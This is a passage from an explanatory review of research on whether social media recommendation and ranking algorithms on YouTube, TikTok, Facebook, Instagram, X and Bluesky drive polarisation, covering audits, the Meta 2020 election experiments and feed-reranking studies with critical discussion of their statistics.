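Few of the topics were partisan. The researchers chose ageing because of the debate about President Biden's age, but deliberately did not mention him in the question. They expect broader search results to have less effect when people have a political reason to resist them. Their one plainly partisan example comes from Google's records after the 2020 election, when people in states that had voted more heavily Republican searched more for "Trump won" or "Trump win" relative to the same phrases about Biden. The correlation across states was 0.53, but individuals may behave differently.

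### Falling down the rabbit hole

YouTube became the best-known case of a recommender feared to lead people step by step towards extremism. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern among 1,181 Americans. From July to December 2020, a browser extension recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them.

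The researchers used experts' lists to identify extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" ones, a milder category that includes men's rights activists and Joe Rogan. They then defined a "rabbit hole" by adding one condition at a time.

| Condition | Participants | Share of all video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
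| It led to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| They did not subscribe to the recommended channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Most views of these channels came from people who had already subscribed to such content. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 per cent of views of alternative videos, and the figure for extremist channels was 85 per cent. About half of the views followed a link from outside YouTube, such as from another social network, which is only slightly more than the 42 per cent for mainstream news.

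The audience also had strong opinions beforehand. Many participants had answered questions about sexism and racial resentment in a 2018 survey, and those who scored high on hostile sexism watched much more alternative and extremist video in 2020. What they watched in 2020 can't have caused their earlier opinions, though what they watched before the survey could have.

The definition excludes some cases that critics of YouTube would want to count. If somebody follows one recommendation to an extremist channel, subscribes and then watches fifty more videos, only the first view counts as a rabbit hole. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound and add that the people most easily drawn in may have been radicalised before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce what it called "borderline content". Three per cent of participants is also not negligible on a platform that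 nearly everybody in the sample used.

Recommendations did help people who were already watching such videos find more. On alternative videos, 48 per cent of recommendations pointed to other alternative videos. But the recommender did not seem to push committed partisans much further towards the extremes. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* describes automated accounts that followed trails of recommendations. On a scale that ends at 1, the average slant moved only from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts, and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing.

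### Separating taste from recommendation on YouTube

The four automated accounts that Hosseinmardi and colleagues built share a real person's viewing history until one goes on copying that person and the others follow only recommendations. The researchers define preference as:

Preference = partisanship of the videos the person watched − partisanship of the videos that a recommendation-following account watched

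YouTube has the same information about all four accounts when they separate, so afterwards they differ in how each chooses its next video. A positive result means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have given someone who simply accepted its suggestions.

The researchers drew 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For people who watched centrist news, the accounts differed little. The more far-right videos people watched, the more their far-right viewing exceeded that of the accounts that followed recommendations. A similar experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

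Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more of them, possibly because the recommender overreacts to the burst. In the new experiment, the real people continued with more partisan videos, but accounts that had the same history but followed recommendations mostly watched less partisan ones. This suggests that the burst was a sign of a change in the person's interests.

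The researchers also tested whether YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to people who have lost interest in them. They had accounts watch far-right videos and then switch to videos from a moderate user's viewing history. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. A few remained on the homepage even after 90 videos, and they faded more slowly for accounts that had watched 120 far-right videos than for those that had watched 30.

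However, the rule-following accounts do not choose as a partisan would. Suppose the sidebar lists 20 videos, two of them far-right. An account that picks at random will choose a far-right video one time in ten, so its viewing will look moderate. A committed viewer may pick one of those two every time. The viewer's taste explains the choice, but the recommender supplied the videos, including some that the viewer might never have found alone. The experiment shows that YouTube did not push passive viewers towards the extremes, but it does not show that extremists would have watched as much extreme content without recommendations.

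The results also apply only to YouTube on desktop computers after 2019. The researchers note that nobody outside the company can rebuild the earlier system, so critics of that system may have been right.

### TikTok in an election year

TikTok's "For You" feed gives users less control than YouTube does, because it plays one recommended video after another and depends little on whom they follow. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 runs with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Language models classified the recommended videos from their transcripts.

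Accounts trained on either party's videos received more material from that side than untrained accounts did, so the algorithm narrowed what they saw in response to viewing habits. The effect was stronger for Republican accounts, which received about 11.5 per cent more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 per cent more from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

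Most of the opposing material attacked the account's own party. Videos criticising Democrats made up 14.2 per cent of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts received, while videos praising Republicans made up 2.9 per cent. For Republican accounts, videos criticising Republicans made up 5.8 per cent and videos praising Democrats 2.3 per cent. As on Twitter in 2023, users could see plenty of material from the other side but little that might persuade them to like it.

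The researchers found that likes, comments and other visible measures of popularity could not explain the Republican advantage. They don't know whether the cause was a rule in the software, the supply of videos or something else. Only 23 per cent of the unique videos had transcripts, so the study provides little evidence about videos without speech. The accounts also never skipped a video, while a real user can swipe away from attack videos after a second, which can lead TikTok to show fewer of them.

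### How many people are in echo chambers

Richard Fletcher, Craig Robertson and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen estimated in 2021 that about 5 per cent of internet news users in seven countries were in partisan online news echo chambers. They used surveys of which outlets people read to identify people who relied on outlets with audiences from one political side. In every country, more people read no online news than were in these echo chambers. The Reuters Institute review by Ross Arguedas and colleagues gives a similar range for Britain, 6 to 8 per cent of the public.

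On YouTube, too, a small minority did most of the viewing of alternative and extremist channels. Only 15 per cent of the participants Chen and colleagues followed watched any alternative channel, and 6 per cent watched any extremist one. About 1.7 per cent of participants accounted for four-fifths of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6 per cent for four-fifths of the time on extremist channels.

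Facebook friendships were also mixed, at least in 2014. For the median liberal, 20 per cent of the friends who stated an ideology were conservatives, and for the median conservative, 18 per cent were liberals. But for a quarter of each group, 9 per cent or fewer of these friends were from the other side, so one-sided friend groups were more common than one-sided choices of news outlet.

Estimates based on whole outlets probably understate polarisation on social media. Green and colleagues examined what more than 1.6 million Twitter accounts shared, and what people shared and saw on Facebook. They found that outlets with apparently moderate audiences often publish individual stories that circulate mainly on one side. Outlet-level estimates would therefore count a conservative as having a balanced news diet even if the only mainstream newspaper stories they saw were ones that embarrass Democrats.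 Braghieri and colleagues found that two-thirds of the variation in slant is between articles from the same outlet. When they gave every article its outlet's average score, their measure of polarisation on Facebook fell from 0.17 to 0.11.

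## What happens when the ranking algorithm is switched on or off

The most direct way to test whether a ranked feed changes people's opinions is to switch ranking on or off for randomly chosen users, because records of what people see and click cannot show this. Researchers working with Meta switched it off for Facebook and Instagram users in 2020 and detected no effect on political attitudes. In 2023, an independent team switched it on for some X users and off for others, and opinions changed only among people who started using the algorithm.

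### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Before the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments on its users with outside academics. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

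Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the experiment on ranking, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They recruited adults, including about 23,000 on Facebook, through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group had a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual one. They predicted that the chronological feed would reduce both issue and affective polarisation.

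The table shows how Facebook feeds changed. The chronological figures in the last three rows are calculated from the percentage changes that the NYU centre reports.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| From opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Political content | 13.5% | about 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% |
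| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | about 1.8% |

Without the ranking algorithm, people saw fewer uncivil posts, which fits the provocation argument, and fewer posts from their own side, which fits the filter bubble argument. But they also saw fewer posts from the other side, because moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences took up more of the feed. They also saw far more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Instagram, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 22 per cent, and uncivil posts did not fall.

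Switching to the chronological feed also cut the time people spent on the platform by about a fifth. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time there each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. Some people in the chronological group spent more time instead on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own ranking algorithms.

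After all this, Guess and colleagues could detect no change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

A null result can rule out only effects large enough for the experiment to detect. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of the Meta project's three Facebook feed experiments on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations over about six weeks. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, which at a steady pace is only about 0.003 every six weeks, so the experiments could have missed a cause responsible for the entire increase. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) objects more generally to the assumption that experiments must be right whenever they conflict with observational studies, and gives the Meta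 experiments as an example.

Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short. They also pointed out that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm continued to influence the people whose posts filled the chronological feeds. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) likewise argues that studies of individual beliefs miss how ranking gradually changes the posts available to everyone.

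The results still led to a public relations dispute. Fortune (2023) quoted Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, as saying there was "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful affective polarisation. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that Talia Stroud, one of the project's two academic leaders, replied that the papers did not support all of Meta's statements. Meagan Phelan, who worked on the papers' publication at the journal *Science*, told Meta that the findings suggested its algorithms were an important part of what kept people divided. The ranking experiment supports neither Clegg nor Phelan very well, because it was too short to rule out an effect of the algorithm and attitudes did not measurably improve without it.

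### Emergency changes during the experiment

Meta altered the ranked feed during the experiment, introducing temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 such changes and point out that Guess and colleagues did not report them.

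The omission matters because the ranked feed was the baseline. If Meta had temporarily reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in it, the chronological feed would look worse by comparison than in an ordinary month. Bagchi and colleagues checked this with a separate set of Meta's data, covering more than a thousand news sources. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24 per cent during a period that ran from 3 November into March.

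As a rough check, suppose the emergency measures caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment. Without them, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.4 per cent of the ranked feed instead of 2.6. That is still less than the 4.4 per cent in the chronological feed, but the gap would be only about half as large. The true figure could be higher or lower because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, the measures covered only part of the experiment, and a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden some of their effect.

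Guess and colleagues did acknowledge in their paper that the results might differ under another ranking system, but that caveat does not tell readers that the system had changed partway through. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, from a later dispute with two of the project's researchers, argues that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures, and that this raises basic questions about the reliability of the data. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could alter its algorithm to look better if it knew that researchers were studying it, but they do not show that Meta did so.

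The dispute probably matters less for polarisation than for misinformation. The emergency measures may have calmed the ranked feed and hidden some of its usual harm. But when another Meta experiment removed reshared posts, content from untrustworthy sources fell by about 31 per cent and polarisation did not detectably change. A temporary fall of 24 per cent is therefore unlikely to have made much difference by itself. It is harder to judge what else the measures did because Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of them.

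### Switching in both directions on X

Another limitation of the Meta experiment is that it tested only the removal of ranking, in people who had used ranked feeds for years. An interviewer in Texas Standard's *Tweaks to social media algorithm have minimal impact on opinion, studies find* suggested that the damage might already have been done, and the guest agreed that this was a fair assessment.

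Gauthier and colleagues could test that idea because X let users choose between its algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. When the experiment began in July 2023, 76 per cent of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About 85 per cent said they mostly or always did. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey fall into four groups, based on the feed they had been using and the feed they were assigned.

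| | Agreement with Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Negative towards Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the chronological feed | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Switched to the algorithm | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Stayed on the algorithm | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Switched to the chronological feed | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The first column shows how closely people's priorities matched Republican priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime. The second concerns the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the third concerns Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

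People who switched to the algorithm ended up more conservative on all three measures than those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Between people who left the algorithm and those who stayed on it, the difference was only 0.02 and could easily have been due to chance. This second comparison included about three times as many people as the first, so a reversal of similar size would very likely have shown up.

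The combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation changed by less than 0.01 standard deviations in either direction. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

An effect of 0.12 is below the usual benchmark for a small effect. Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, calls the changes "small but meaningful" and asks what several years of exposure might do if seven weeks can shift opinions. The table gives a partial answer, since after seven weeks the newcomers to the algorithm were about as conservative as the people who had been using it all along. If the two groups are otherwise comparable, most of the effect appears early and then levels off, so it would be wrong to simply extrapolate from weeks to years.

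### What the algorithm showed people

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, which gave a total of about 269,000 posts from each kind of feed. A language model, Llama 3, labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
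| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, but liberal posts still outnumbered them by almost two to one, probably because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The biggest political change was a 58 per cent fall in posts from news outlets. Earlier the same year, Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's ranking pushed down Reuters and the *New York Times*.

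The cause of the shift in opinion is uncertain. People who switched to the algorithm saw more posts from conservative activists and fewer from liberal news outlets. They may have changed their minds because they met new arguments, or because they saw less of the reporting that would have countered those arguments. Gauthier and colleagues changed the whole feed at once, so they cannot say how much each change contributed.

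Exposure alone is a poor explanation for the shift in opinion. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts shown to Democrats from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, but the share shown to Republicans and independents rose only from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. Yet the shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers suggest that Republicans and independents were more receptive to conservative messages. The kind of post may also have mattered, because the algorithm particularly increased both groups' exposure to activists from their own side.

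### Why switching off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose somebody switches from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, sees posts from strangers, and decides to follow ten conservative activists. If the person later switches back, the activists' posts will still appear in the chronological feed because the person now follows them.

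There is evidence for the first half of this explanation. Among participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, people who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts than people who stayed on the chronological feed (11.7 per cent compared with 8.0 per cent), but no more likely to follow liberal ones. If they had switched back at the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the algorithm did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

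This could explain why the results on X and Meta differ. Guess and colleagues switched off ranking for people whose friends, pages and groups already reflected years of recommendations, so their feeds may have kept much of the algorithm's influence. The Meta result would then be weak evidence of what happens when people first encounter a ranking algorithm.

The second half of this explanation has less support. Nobody in the experiment started using the algorithm and then stopped, and the researchers did not survey people again months later. They infer persistence by combining results from different groups. The evidence on follows is also limited. The comparison between 11.7 and 8.0 per cent involves 556 people, so the difference amounts to about ten of them. Ten people can hardly account for a shift of 5 to 7 percentage points in a whole group's political opinions, so part of the effect probably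 came directly from the posts the algorithm displayed.

The asymmetry could instead reflect the kind of person who chooses a chronological feed. The algorithm is the default on X, and avoiding it takes effort. People who avoided it were slightly older, more likely to be white or have a degree, and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But they acknowledge that people who avoid algorithms may differ in ways the survey missed, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts. These people might be unusually sensitive to a feed they didn't choose, while regular users of the algorithm might have learned to ignore much of what they see.

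The table of opinions counts somewhat against this explanation. If the two kinds of user were different to begin with, the newcomers would be unlikely to end up so close to the long-term users on all three questions, though this could be a coincidence. The direct test would be to switch people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, switch them back, and see whether their opinions return to what they were.

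Outside researchers mostly accepted the experiment but disagreed about what to emphasise. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra says the persistence of the effect is probably the experiment's most important contribution, while the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán says nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, warns against assuming that other social networks influence their users in the same way.

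The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi considers the findings complementary to Meta's. He attributes the shift to ranking by engagement, which happened to favour conservative posts in that setting, and thinks other political positions could benefit elsewhere. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of engagement ranking from the influence of X's owner. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But Huszár and colleagues found a similar advantage for right-wing parties on Twitter in 2020, before Elon Musk bought it, so ownership is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

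### Is it polarisation?

On average, the algorithm shifted users' views in one direction. But if only Republicans and independents moved, they ended up further from Democrats, which would also be issue polarisation.

The possible gap is large enough to matter. Democrats made up 46 per cent of the sample. If they made up the same share of those who had been on the chronological feed, and did not move at all, the others must have moved by about 0.22 standard deviations to produce an average of 0.12. The gap between Democrats and the rest would have grown by the same amount.

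Gauthier and colleagues do not claim to have found issue polarisation, because their sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. Establishing it would require a larger experiment that showed a real difference between the parties' responses. The experiment would also have to separate Republicans from independents, since a rightward move by independents changes the political centre without pulling the two parties apart.

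Better survey questions would also help. Very few Democrats thought the Trump investigations unacceptable to begin with, so the question left them almost no room to become more supportive. If the algorithm had pushed Democrats to the left on this subject and Republicans to the right, the survey could have recorded only the Republican shift.

The near-zero estimate for affective polarisation is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure covered 3,337 people, leaving out most independents, and about two-thirds of those covered were Democrats. If Republicans were as likely as other participants to have started on the chronological feed, the result for Republicans who might have been affected is based on about 250 people, split between the two feeds. The study could easily have missed a change in how they felt about Democrats.

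An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds, comes closer to testing hostility. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. A feed that ranked posts by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with a chronological feed. People using the engagement-ranked feed came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, although they did not post, like or share differently.

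Affective polarisation involves becoming hostile oneself, which is different from believing that other people are hostile. That belief can also be accurate, since these users did see more outrage. But they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not hold on a platform where the two parties are more evenly represented.

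## What happens when the content of the feed is changed

Switching ranking off changes many things in a feed at once. Facebook's chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts but more politics and more untrustworthy sources, so a harm from one change could have hidden a benefit from another. Other researchers have kept the ranked feed and changed one kind of content in it. This is a better test of the two arguments against algorithms, which are that they polarise people by showing them too many like-minded posts (the filter bubble argument) or too many hostile ones (the provocation argument).

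### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how one-sided American Facebook feeds were in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 per cent from opposing ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. But political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw.

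As part of the Meta election project, the researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For about half the participants, Facebook pushed down everything from like-minded sources as far as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

| Share of the feed | Usual feed | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
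| From opposing sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

The change did not significantly affect how long people spent on Facebook. They became more likely to comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to engage with the opposing posts they saw.

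Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political outcomes after the election, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity, positions on issues and belief in false claims. None changed significantly. This null result is informative because the study would usually have detected an effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations. Estimates for the other outcomes were less precise, but the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight. They also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as people whose feeds had been the most like-minded beforehand, and found no significant effects.

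The experiment changed people's political reading less than it appears from the table. On a typical day, participants saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143. If 13.5 per cent of the 51 missing posts were political, as in the usual feed, people saw about seven fewer like-minded political posts a day. They could still get their side's arguments from television, other websites and friends.

Nyhan and colleagues also point out that adding like-minded posts might do harm even if removing them does no good. They did not test this, for ethical reasons. They also could not undo the effects of earlier years on Facebook, though the results did not differ between new and long-time users.

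Another Meta experiment removed reshared posts and also had no detectable effect on people's opinions, as Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023). In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues list it as one of four Meta experiments with null effects on polarisation, along with those on chronological feeds, like-minded sources and the removal of political advertisements.

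### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, so they could not determine what happens when an algorithm supplies more of it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that looked like YouTube.

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and returned a week later to watch videos on that subject. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side. After each video, participants picked the next from four recommendations, until they had seen five videos. The balanced version of the site recommended two videos from each side, while the slanted version recommended three from the same side as the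 video just watched and one from the other.

The researchers measured policy opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The three experiments could detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on this scale, and most of the estimated effects were not significant. The exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations finished 0.03 further to the right than those who got balanced ones. Among moderates who had started with a conservative video, the difference was 0.05. The second experiment covered the same subject and did not find these effects. None of the three found a significant effect on affective polarisation.

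The slanted site changed people's viewing less than its design suggests. Suppose somebody starts with a liberal video and then picks at random from the recommendations. The first choice has a 75 per cent chance of being liberal. If the person picks a conservative video, the site next offers three conservative ones, so the chance of a liberal video falls to 62.5 per cent for the second choice, 56 per cent for the third and 53 per cent for the fourth. The average is 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent on the balanced site, a difference of about half a video over four choices.

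Real participants differed by a similar amount or less. Slanted recommendations raised the like-minded share of the videos people chose by 12 percentage points for conservatives and 6 for liberals, or about half a video and a quarter of a video. The researchers note that their average session of 23 minutes was much longer than the median exposure of 101 seconds in comparable experiments, but most of what the two groups watched in that time did not differ. The results are good evidence that a moderately slanted recommender does not convert people in one sitting, but they tell us little about the effects of a feed that is one-sided for months.

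The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea more directly. About 1,000 people watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference to their opinions. But moderates shifted modestly towards whichever side's videos they had watched, so the videos could persuade people.

### Less hostility on X

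Nyhan and colleagues pushed down posts from like-minded sources regardless of content, so a friend's post about their party's childcare plan was treated the same as one calling the other party's voters traitors. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, targeted only the hostile kind. They did this on X during the 2024 American election campaign, without the company's cooperation. The team's earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method.

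Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed before it appeared. Software first picked out the political posts. A language model then checked each of these for eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
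- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to mix socially with the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the attitudes measured. A post that only calls the other party's voters traitors might score 1. If it also tells readers to end friendships with them, rejects any compromise in Congress and wants the next election cancelled, it scores 4. Even at this threshold, a third of the political posts in participants' feeds counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6 per cent of everything participants saw.

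For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, who could still find them by scrolling far enough. For another group, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the reader's politics. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that they had avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship.

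The table shows the effects on the 1,256 people who finished, compared with the control groups. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Less hostile content | More hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed the day after | +2.11° (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48° (−4.79 to −0.17) |
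| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed within the feed | +3.24° (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56° (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, surveyed within the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, surveyed within the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on warmth did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey, but the change in warmth remained a day after the experiment ended. Participants are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74 per cent said the extension had not affected their experience, and the rest guessed at changes it had not made.

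The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the result was "surprisingly clean". Less hostility made people warmer and more made them colder, but both intervals for the final survey come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues had aimed for a sample that would detect a 2-degree effect 95 per cent of the time. Judging by the width of the intervals, the real chance was about 50 per cent or lower. Studies with so little power tend to overestimate the effects they find, so the true figures may be below 2 degrees. Still, the results from two separate groups agree, so the whole effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

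The sizes of the two effects are also puzzling. Removing nearly all hostile posts warmed people's feelings about as much as adding 23 per cent more cooled them. If every hostile post had the same influence, the removal should have had about four times the effect. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain this. The inserted posts may also have had more influence, since they came from other participants' feeds and would often have been from accounts the reader had never seen.

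Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly in either group. People who saw less hostility liked 4.15 per cent of posts instead of 4.96, and reposted 0.46 per cent instead of 0.74. The study was too small to tell whether those declines were real, which matters to a company that depends on engagement.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

Piccardi and colleagues tested a single change on one platform for a week, while the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, run by Stray and colleagues, tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. The team chose two of the rankings and picked the other three through a competition among researchers. Participants again used a browser extension, which could reorder, add or remove posts.

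Their measure of affective polarisation combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. A negative number in the table means polarisation fell relative to that of people with unchanged feeds.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 |
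| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 |
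| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

Only four results were statistically significant: Add News, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic and the combined result. The differences between the rankings were not significant, so the results don't establish which is best. The gap between the top two rows could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that moving toxic posts down made the difference.

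The combined result is itself fragile. It is a little over twice its standard error, which is enough for significance in a single test, but Stray and colleagues had preregistered ten main outcomes, and the result would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing that many. In its favour, they had also committed in advance to combining the five rankings, and all five estimates have the same sign.

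The researchers found no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other side, knowledge of the news, support for political violence and beliefs about how much opponents support it. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest, at 0.068, with Add News, one of the two rankings that reduced polarisation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that seeing more news about the other side may be depressing.

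The effect on engagement differed by platform. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The extension covered only desktop computers, where people averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X, so time fell by about 7 per cent on Facebook and rose by about 11 per cent on X. Diverse Approval instead cut time on X by half a minute a day. The team does not know why the platforms differed.

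### Who stayed in the study

The Challenge's reported sample is 9,386 people, but 17,095 installed the extension and only 3,739 answered the last survey. The sample leaves out people who removed the extension within a week. Everybody's feed stayed the same for at least the first 14 days, so a new ranking cannot have driven them away. Their early departure makes the sample less typical of social media users but does not bias the comparison between groups.

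Dropout after the feeds changed is more worrying, because people who disliked their new feed could have quit. Stray and colleagues found that people with changed feeds were as likely to answer a later survey as people with unchanged ones, which is reassuring. But only 53 per cent of the sample answered at least one of the two later surveys. Because the analysis follows changes within each person, the polarisation estimates are based on about 5,000 of the 9,386 participants.

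The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but people answered the last survey in mid-January. By then, the two bridging rankings had been running for about four months. The other three had been running for just over three months on X and Reddit, and for less than three on Facebook.

### Warmth and gaps

Stray and colleagues report that the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, which they describe as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But Piccardi and colleagues asked only how warm people felt towards the other party, while the gap in the Challenge can also shrink because people like their own party less.

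Suppose someone rates their own party at 75 degrees and the other party at 40. The gap shrinks by 2 degrees whether their rating of the other party rises to 42 or their rating of their own party falls to 73, but only the first change means they like opponents a little more.

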